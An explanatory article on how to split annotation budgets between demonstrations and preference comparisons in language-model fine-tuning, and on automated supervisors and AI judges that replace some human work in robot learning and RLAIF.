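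## Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons in language models

A company that wants to improve a language model can pay the same annotators to write example answers to prompts or to choose the better of two answers. Researchers call training on the written answers supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning with text instead of movements. Training on the choices is preference fine-tuning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as common practice, but this order doesn't determine how much to spend on each stage.

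Comparisons can reward answers that the annotator could not have written. Suppose an annotator's own summaries deserve 5 points out of 10, and the model's summaries are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Demonstrations pull the model towards 5. If the annotator can reliably tell which of two model summaries is better, the winners average 6.7, and some of them score above 9. Demonstrations, however, can show the model something it never does by itself.

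### How DPO learns from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward model and the practice that follows with a single loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of the practice stage:

maximise the average of r(x,y), minus β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward. The reference model π_ref is normally the model after SFT, and β sets the price of moving away from it. As in the derivation of AWAC, the best policy rescales the old one:

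π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it is very expensive. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains depends only on the policy:

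L_DPO = −log σ(β·Δ)

Δ = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Before training, π equals π_ref, so Δ is 0 and the predicted preference is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ is log 4 = 1.39. With β = 0.1, the prediction rises to only 53%, so minimizing the loss continues to increase Δ. The model generates no new answers during this training, which makes DPO an offline method.

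### A thousand training runs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how to divide a fixed number of examples between the two stages. They did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly with two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Each run trained a model for one of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, or solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% were demonstrations and the rest comparisons. Runs that used both kinds of data applied SFT first, then DPO. Runs without demonstrations applied DPO directly to the untuned model.

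With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best splits contained more comparisons, often three for every demonstration. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced DPO with KTO, another offline method.

Demonstrations may do better at small budgets partly because of the training settings. SFT and DPO each made two passes over their data in batches of 16, so 1,000 examples gave only 125 updates, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. A small set of comparisons could therefore hardly change the model, however informative it was.

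A bad split could waste much of the budget. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%, even though the larger set had 15,000 demonstrations instead of 1,250 and 5,000 comparisons instead of 3,750. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

### Why comparisons alone fail at mathematics

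The trend towards comparisons did not hold when there were no demonstrations. On the smaller models, DPO without SFT brought little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations solved it and raised results on the mathematics test by 15–20%.

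The DPO formula helps explain this. Suppose the untuned model works through a problem in the required steps once in a million answers and otherwise states only a number, and that a worked solution's reward is 1 higher than a bare number's. With β = 0.1, the formula for π* multiplies the odds of a worked solution by exp(10), about 22,000, so the best policy still gives one only about 2% of the time. If a few demonstrations first raise the starting rate to 10%, the best policy gives a worked solution more than 99.9% of the time. Lowering β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, and this did improve the mathematics results slightly.

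The choice of pairs probably contributed. All the answers in the mathematics comparisons came from a Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 demonstrations, so most pairs would have consisted of two worked solutions. A model can learn from such pairs which solution is better, but not that it should show its working. The runs "without demonstrations" also depended on those 1,000 demonstrations, although the budget did not include them.

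Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 test answers from each model. The untuned model often replied with a single phrase. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it attempted more steps but didn't use the required format. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons instead, the average was 446.

One question asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, where one pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much. The untuned model answered $200. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps neatly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and answered $94. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons repeated one meaningless line of arithmetic and never reached an answer. The model trained on both gave the correct price, $104.

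A warm start may not require new demonstrations. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred answers in the comparisons, which requires no extra annotation. This might work less well than fresh demonstrations, since Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results in early experiments when they reused prompts in both stages.

The cold start also occurs in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *BAGEN* (2026) trained language models to estimate, as an interval, how much of a budget an agent would still need. Without SFT, the models didn't reliably learn to give intervals and ended up declaring every task impossible.

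### What $10,000 buys

Measuring a budget by the number of examples treats a written demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates that human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. The table shows what $10,000 buys when a demonstration costs $1.00 and when it costs $6.70, which is ten times the price of a comparison.

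| Share of money for demonstrations | Comparisons at $0.67 | Demonstrations at $1.00 | Demonstrations at $6.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10,000 | 1,493 |
| 75% | 3,731 | 7,500 | 1,119 |
| 50% | 7,463 | 5,000 | 746 |
| 25% | 11,194 | 2,500 | 373 |
| 10% | 13,433 | 1,000 | 149 |

At the first price, a quarter of the budget buys 2,500 demonstrations and the rest buys about 11,200 comparisons. This mix is close to the one that did well in the experiments with large budgets.

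When a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, giving up one demonstration pays for ten comparisons instead of one and a half, so the best mix should contain fewer demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated this cost ratio and several others for mathematics and instruction following. Under most of the ratios, buying some demonstrations first and then spending more on comparisons worked best. Additional demonstrations were worthwhile only with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

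However, the demonstrations needed for a warm start also become more expensive. If a mathematics model needs 1,000 of them, they cost $1,000 at the first price and $6,700 at the second, which leaves enough for only 4,925 comparisons. A team should therefore buy fewer demonstrations as their price rises, but may have to spend a larger share of its budget on them.

Computing adds little to these costs. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor rented for $1.75 an hour. Partly for this reason, Raghavendra and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the balance could be different for much larger ones.

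The results are also limited because DPO and KTO learn from a fixed set of answers. The comparisons don't cover the new answers the model gives as it improves, and an online method might learn more from each comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations, scored the answers for the mathematics comparisons, and judged the final summaries and helpful answers. The prices for human annotation therefore come from different work than the data they are applied to, and people's mistakes would raise the number of comparisons needed.

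### How precise the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the experiments with three model families and up to 14 billion parameters. They looked for all the splits that come close to the best one:

performance of the split ≥ (1 − ε) × performance of the best split

With ε = 10%, these splits covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks. The covered range generally widened with model size and as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons. Wang and colleagues caution that model size has this effect partly because 10% of a higher score is a larger margin.

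This can be consistent with the finding that a good split can replace three quarters of the data, because learning curves are flat at large budgets, where a difference of a few per cent in performance can correspond to several times as many examples. The split therefore matters more to a buyer who cares about spending less than to one who cares about the final score. Wang and colleagues used mostly the same data sets as Raghavendra and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

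Splitting the budget evenly is not a safe default. With a 5% tolerance, an even split was good enough in only 20% of cases for helpfulness and 40% for instruction following with Llama models, and in 60% for instruction following with Qwen models. Wang and colleagues recommend testing five splits on a small model and using the middle of the range that works. This method met the 5% tolerance in at least 90% of cases in the same three settings.

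Their procedure saves computing but not annotation. The small model has to train at the full target budget, including once on demonstrations only and once on comparisons only. A team with a budget of 10,000 examples therefore needs 10,000 of each type, in total twice as many as the final model will use. The test is cheap for a team that already has large data sets from earlier projects, but it doesn't help one that is about to hire annotators.

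### When a program can check the answer

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tested this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an on-policy method. For each problem, the model writes four answers, a program scores them, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

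If only one of four answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. People only have to supply the problem and its correct result. A wide range of splits worked well here too, although the results fluctuated more.

Models trained with checkable rewards still face a cold start. If a model samples four answers to a problem and all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets a mix of right and wrong answers on only 4% of problems. If demonstrations raise its success rate to 20%, it gets a mix on 59% of problems.

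How many demonstrations to use depends on what the model is for. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) divided 100,000 mathematics examples between SFT and reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. Accuracy on mathematics rose with the share of SFT up to about 70%. On other kinds of reasoning, such as code and logic puzzles, the models did best with only 10%, the lowest share tested. Each example counted equally, but an SFT example needs a full solution, while a reinforcement learning example needs only a final result. If people had to write the solutions, using 10% SFT would be much cheaper than using 70%.

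In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about DNA and RNA. With eight passes through the data in total, one to three passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar biology, about 78% for DNA. SFT alone gave 71% for one model and 68% for another, and reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixture. A pass of reinforcement learning takes more computing than a pass of SFT, so the schedules used different amounts of computing.

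Some of the apparent weakness of demonstrations comes from having too few per problem. Reinforcement learning typically lets the model try each problem several times, while SFT often uses one solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gave SFT as many answers as reinforcement learning had generated, eight per problem, and the two then generalised about equally well. SFT did better with a chosen mixture of answers, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the method still depends on it.

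In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning beat SFT on the first attempt when each problem had one written solution. With an average of 23 solutions per problem, which few projects could pay people to write, SFT followed by reinforcement learning was best on the first attempt, and SFT alone was best when one correct answer in 8 or 32 attempts was enough.

Buyers also need to know which demonstrations are worth paying for, and a model's score after SFT is a poor guide. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a model trained on varied demonstrations scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained repeatedly on the same examples, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning.

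More demonstrations help in hard mathematics. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), increasing the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 20,000 raised accuracy on a competition test from 15% to about 24%. Combining the larger set with reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 33%.

### What expert work costs now

Outside mathematics and code, a program usually can't check whether an answer is good, so AI companies pay professionals to define what a good answer is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about these workers, describes a project where several hundred people wrote prompts, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. According to the feature, companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria.

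The project belonged to Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor listed an average rate of $86 an hour and paid out about $2 million a day. Later in 2026, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reported an average of $111 an hour and payouts of more than $4 million a day. Doctors could earn $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions up to $150 for poets and up to $45 for a worker who captions and rates videos.

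These are rates for specialists on one platform. Across the industry, Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average at $31 an hour in early 2026, based on job listings. Rates for similar work also vary widely between platforms. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates from $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance. Dagens PS also cites workers who reported getting as little as €3 an hour after recruiters had promised €26.

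At expert rates, $10,000 is a small budget. Suppose a specialist earns $111 an hour and needs two hours to write an answer or ten minutes to compare two answers. A demonstration then costs $222 and a comparison $18.50, a ratio of 12 to 1, so the budget buys 45 demonstrations or 540 comparisons. Both numbers are below 1,000 examples, the threshold under which Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations alone work best. However, they measured that threshold with demonstrations and comparisons priced equally, and on much simpler tasks.

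A list of criteria is expensive to write but can be reused. A list that takes the specialist three hours to write costs $333 at the same rate. If it is used to score 200 answers during training, that comes to $1.67 per answer, provided that a model does the scoring instead of the specialist.

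## Replacing part of the human's work with a learned supervisor

A language model can replace some human supervision by scoring answers in a specialist's place. In robotics, automatic supervisors can monitor an arm during training and take over when it stops making progress. Some follow fixed rules, while others learn from recordings of earlier attempts. They spare people much of the steering, but most need human work beforehand.

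### One demonstration and three rules

For their plug-inserting arm, Liu and colleagues automated the operator's interventions with a system called AutoSERL (July 2026). It doesn't learn when to intervene but relies on geometry. An operator records one demonstration and marks two points on it, a safe position before contact and a later position where the plug is in stable contact with the socket. Three rules then do the operator's job:

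1. A window moves along the demonstration as the attempt proceeds. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the program moves the arm to within 5 mm of it.
2. If the arm advances less than 5 mm along the demonstration in 20 steps while it is between the two marked points, the program takes it back to the safe position and replays the recording up to the contact point.
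3. Once an attempt succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening for the rest of training.

The baseline was HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and an operator who made corrections. The table shows how many minutes of training each method needed to succeed in all 50 test attempts.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 |
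| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL needed 154 minutes in total, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL. With 20 demonstrations but no interventions, the same learning algorithm never got above 40% success in the time AutoSERL took. AutoSERL's policy also improved on its only demonstration, inserting the plug in 54 steps instead of 99.

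In these tests, however, the objects always started in the same place. A person also still entered the success labels by hand and presumably had to watch for the moment of success, which ends an attempt. AutoSERL therefore reduces steering and saves some training time, but the operator still has to be present.

### Detecting that an attempt has stalled

AutoSERL can recognise trouble only by comparing the arm's position with one recording. UniIntervene (June 2026) estimates whether the attempt is getting anywhere. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, first train a value network on recorded successes and failures. In a successful attempt of T steps, step t gets the value t/(T − 1), which rises from 0 to 1. Every step of a failed attempt gets 0. During practice, the supervisor then works as follows:

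1. A vision-language model takes the camera image, the instruction and the action the policy is about to take. It predicts a compact description of the next image and estimates the value from that prediction.
2. The supervisor calculates a risk from the changes in value over the last eight steps.
3. If the risk is too high, it searches a memory for the state most similar to the current one and retrieves a better state that the robot reached later in the same recording.
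4. It produces eight actions that move the arm towards this target.

The risk is

risk(t) = (1 − V(t)) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · [0.005 − ΔV(t − i)], for i = 0 to 7

where ΔV is the change in value over one step. A gain of 0.005 per step is the pace of an attempt that takes 200 steps. If the plug is at V = 0.3 and makes no progress for eight steps, the risk is 0.7 × 5.7 × 0.005 = 0.02. If the value rises by 0.01 per step up to 0.3, the risk is −0.02. With the published threshold, the supervisor takes over when its risk estimate is zero or higher, so it reacts to slow progress much as people do. A person can still take over if something unsafe or unfamiliar happens.

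Deng and colleagues added this supervisor to HIL-SERL and tested it on five tasks: picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL alone and 54% for a vision-language-action model trained only on demonstrations. The reported 8.6% gain over HIL-SERL is relative. With 100 test attempts per method, a difference of seven points could be due to chance. The reduction in human effort is clearer, with people controlling the arm for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL alone. With another automatic supervisor, which predicts failures instead of measuring progress, people controlled the arm for 24.6% of steps and average success was 77%.

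These percentages don't count the recordings used to build the supervisor. For the memory module, Deng and colleagues chose 120 pairs of states from 40,742 candidate stretches of equal length. Each stretch starts at a different step, so the recordings must contain more than 40,000 steps. HIL-SERL learned a similar task from scratch in 32,000 steps. The first use of UniIntervene on a task may therefore take more human effort than it saves, unless the recordings already exist.

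### A supervisor that learns beside the policy

UniIntervene's supervisor is finished before the policy starts to practise, so it can't adapt as the policy improves. In October 2026, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replaced it with a scheduler that learns during practice. The scheduler repeatedly gives control to one of three controllers:

- the policy that is learning the task
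- trajectory correction, which steers the arm towards a point on a recorded demonstration
- CodePolicy, a program that locates the objects and follows a plan made of movements, gripper actions and pauses

A critic learns a value for each choice. Its reward is the task reward minus small costs for using either kind of help and for long stretches of control. If a controller runs for k steps and collects a reward of R, the learning target is

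R + γᵏ · Q(next state, best available controller)

With γ = 0.99, the value of the next state is discounted to 82% after a stretch of 20 steps and to 55% after 60, so help that takes longer is worth less.

The scheduler could learn early that CodePolicy is reliable and then never let the policy act, so it wouldn't detect that the policy had improved. To prevent this, the program regularly blocks all automatic help for a period, which it lengthens if the arm keeps up with the demonstration and shortens if the arm strays too far. On a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from 0% to 88% during training, and its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

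All steps taken with help go into both of HIL-SERL's buffers, as human corrections do. The table compares the resulting policies on five tasks, with 60 test attempts per task. Human control is the share of training steps in which a person steered.

| Method | Average success (%) | Success with the ring (%) | Average human control (%) | Human control, folding a towel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7 | 83.3 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
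| AutoSERL | 73.7 | 53.3 | 14.3 | 33.6 |
| UniIntervene | 83.7 | 85.0 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7 | 88.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

AutoSERL did much worse with the ring than on the tasks it was originally tested on, in which the robot already holds the object. In one attempt, the gripper closed beside the ring, and AutoSERL guided the arm back to the recorded path without reopening the gripper. The arm then went through the rest of the movement without the ring.

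UniIntervene no longer had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL, although people still steered much less with it. This part of the comparison may not be like for like. UniIntervene's rates of human control on the tube and whiteboard tasks, 15.8% and 10.9%, are the same as in the earlier paper, so Lin and colleagues may have reused the old training runs. HIL-SERL's rate on the whiteboard task rose from 30.5% to 63.1% between the two papers, which shows how much an intervention rate can depend on the operator and the setup.

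With UniIntervene++, some form of intervention still controlled the arm for 56% of training steps, about as often as HIL-SERL's operator did. CodePolicy provided most of the useful help. Without it, success fell to zero on both tasks that Lin and colleagues tested, because the policy rarely succeeded during training. Without trajectory correction, success was 50% with the ring and 47% with the towel. Choosing controllers at random with fixed probabilities gave 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler. Learning when to help therefore added 5 to 13 percentage points to a system that already contained a plan for the task. Somebody has to supply such a plan for each new task, and Lin and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

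### Practising only the parts that fail

A long task gives a supervisor more to do, but the robot may need help with only a small part of it. Suppose a pretrained policy completes each of four stages of a task 95% of the time and a fifth stage 50% of the time. It then completes the whole task 0.95⁴ × 0.5 = 41% of the time. Perfecting the four good stages would raise this to 50%, while bringing the weak stage up to 95% would raise it to 77%.

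*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) presents PARTS, which concentrates practice on such weak stages. The pretrained policy stays fixed. For each weak stage, a small second policy learns to correct the pretrained policy's actions and is rewarded only for completing that stage. In sorting LEGO bricks, for example, the pretrained policy had learned from recordings with larger bricks and often didn't close the gripper far enough. The second policy could change only how far the gripper opened.

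A person identifies the weak stages and writes a specification for each, including where it starts, which movements may change and what counts as success. AI coding agents turn the specification into three programs. One controls when the second policy acts, another checks for success, and the third resets the scene if the robot can do so. For the LEGO task, success means lifting the brick at least 5 cm and holding it for one second. People compare the programs' decisions with labelled attempts, and the agents revise the code.

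After 29 minutes of practice with PARTS, success in moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%. After 17 minutes, the share of LEGO bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. Success in putting two earbuds into their case, a harder task, rose from about 10% to 40%. With the same amount of robot time, three other ways of improving the pretrained policy reached 70%, 65% and 20% on the cable task. None of them used human corrections in these tests, so the results don't compare PARTS with an operator who steps in.

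Su and colleagues don't report how many human hours the method saves. The practice took minutes, but the pretrained policy had first learned from task demonstrations: 100 for the cable, 8.5 hours of recordings for the earbuds and 10.7 hours for the LEGO bricks. Most of the earbud recordings and all of the LEGO ones came from a public data set, so other people had already done that work.

### AI judges in place of human comparisons

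For language models, the comparable step is to let an AI model compare the answers, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested it directly against human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave a language model a text and two summaries, asked it to reason about which was better, and then read off the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because models can favour whichever summary comes first, the researchers repeated the question with the order reversed and averaged the results. If summary A gets 70% when shown first and 40% when shown second, its label is 55%. Reward learning and practice then proceed as with human labels.

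Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those the model produced before this training 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the labels came from people. For helpful answers, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a direct comparison, neither kind of feedback was significantly better on either task. On a third task, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% before either kind of training.

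Lee and colleagues estimated the cost at $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label, at 2023 prices. The AI labels for summaries agreed with confident human judgments 78% of the time. If the other 22% were random errors, then by the formula for flipped answers, it would take 3.2 times as many AI labels as correct labels to get the same information, and the AI labels would still cost less than a third as much as human ones. But some of the errors are systematic. When the order of a pair was reversed, the largest model still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. Averaging the results from both orders removes much of this bias, but it doesn't correct a preference for long answers.

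The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) supports the basic result, concluding that AI feedback can match human feedback in summarisation and dialogue, though many of the same problems remain. A learned classifier can also reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier that reads a language model's internal signals supplied the labels. The competing method used 50,000 human labels, 100 times as much human annotation. Human judges preferred answers from the model trained on the classifier's labels when training used IPO, a relative of DPO. With DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the model trained on the 50,000 human labels gave better answers.

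### Sending each pair to a person or a model

A project can also pay people to label only the comparisons that a model is likely to get wrong. Suppose it has 30,000 pairs. At the prices above, human labels for all of them cost $20,100 and AI labels cost $1,800. Sending 20% of the pairs to people and the rest to the model costs $5,460. If the model errs on 22% of pairs and people make no mistakes, having people label a random 20% leaves an error rate of 17.6%. If the 20% includes half of the model's errors, the error rate is 11%.

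In 2025, Miranda and colleagues proposed a way to choose which pairs humans should label. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), their method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the most promising mixture. They tested the reward models directly and used them to select the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefit carries over to training a policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* trains policies with DPO, using human labels for selected pairs and AI labels for the rest. It also examines whose preferences the human labels should represent, since an AI judge may be accurate for some groups of people and inaccurate for others.

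*CropReward* (2026) uses AI judges more cautiously, to compare ways to crop a photo. Five models vote on each of 106,995 pairs. If all five agree, two people label the pair, and if the vote is close, six people do. These people don't see the models' votes, and the majority of their labels decides the result. This saves human labels on easy pairs, but when all the models make the same mistake, the pair gets the fewest human labels. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends uncertain cases from a reward model to a stronger AI judge that costs more to run, instead of to people.

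Adding some human labels to a large set of AI labels doesn't necessarily correct the AI's bias. Lee and colleagues found no improvement over human labels alone when they combined the two. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias and then subtract it:

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

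The average covers only pairs that have both labels. The same idea works for a simple percentage. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 68% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. Pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 500 human ones gives 69.3%, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones. Subtracting the judge's measured bias of 13 percentage points from 70% gives 57%. The 500 pairs have to resemble the rest, or the program must reweight them. Xia and colleagues report results close to those from fully human-labelled data in sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks.

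### The human work that remains

None of these systems removes people entirely:

| System | Human work before training | Human work during training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL | one demonstration, two marked points | success labels |
| UniIntervene | recorded successes and failures | steering for 14.6% of steps |
| UniIntervene++ | demonstrations, a plan for each task | steering for 0.8% of steps, mainly for safety |
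| PARTS | demonstrations, specifications, reviewing the programs | some resets, checking the earbud labels |
| AI feedback | instructions for the judge | rating the results |

The 0.8% for UniIntervene++ is very little steering. Its shortest run, with the USB connector, took 18,000 steps (29 minutes), and people controlled the arm for 0.96% of those steps, or about 17 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate for that task, a run of the same length would need 15 minutes of steering. But in either case, a person who has to be ready to stop the arm at any moment spends the full 29 minutes on it. Most takeovers happened early in training, when the policy was still unsafe, so the operator might be able to leave after that, though Lin and colleagues don't report trying this. *AutoIntervene* (2026) automates only the decision to hand over control, and a person still makes every correction.

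Success labels are easy to automate only when success is easy to see. An earbud lying on top of its case looks much like one properly in place, so Su and colleagues had a person check those labels. If a program counted both as successes, the robot would receive the full reward for leaving the earbud on top. A person also had to pull the earbuds out of the case between attempts because the robot couldn't.

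The supervisor needs checking too, and an automatic score can be misleading. Deng and colleagues report that UniIntervene detects moments for intervention with an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But a program had marked those moments using the system's own value estimates, so the score doesn't show whether a person would have intervened. It also doesn't measure how good the help was. When the researchers removed the retrieved target states, the score stayed at 0.88 while success on two tasks fell from 95% to 85%. In the RLAIF experiments, checking whether the cheaper labels had worked took about 18,000 human ratings.

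### How a supervisor inherits mistakes

A supervisor that learns from people's interventions can copy their flaws. UniIntervene's value labels rise steadily through every successful attempt, whatever the arm is doing. If an operator hesitates for 20 steps in a 100-step success, the label still rises by 0.01 per step, twice the pace that counts as adequate progress. A supervisor that has learned these labels well may therefore let the robot hesitate too. In a failed attempt, even a perfect approach to the socket gets a value of 0.

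The corrective actions come from behaviour cloning, so they can include clumsy movements. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only about 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. UniIntervene keeps only stretches of data in which the estimated value rises sharply. This should remove many bad corrections, but the same value network also determines when the supervisor intervenes. If it wrongly gives a high value to a plug resting against the faceplate, that position can be stored in the memory as a target, and the supervisor won't intervene there. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that poor value estimates can trigger help too early or too late, and that recovery is less reliable for failures missing from the memory.

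AutoSERL shows that inflexible help can do harm even when the demonstration is successful. Without the recovery rule, its guidance made learning worse than no help, because it could lead the arm into positions close to failure. In the drawer task, a policy that received help throughout training improved until about step 19,500 and then declined, partly because the program misclassified small, careful movements as being stuck.

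The policy doesn't have to inherit all of these mistakes. In AutoSERL, UniIntervene and UniIntervene++, it still learns from a task reward, which is how AutoSERL's arm learned a trajectory little more than half as long as its demonstration. An AI judge's mistakes are harder for the policy to avoid because the judge's labels define the reward. None of the four robot papers trains a supervisor on deliberately poor interventions, so the size of their effect on the policy is unknown. One could test this directly by training one supervisor on a skilled operator's corrections and another on a beginner's, then comparing the resulting policies.
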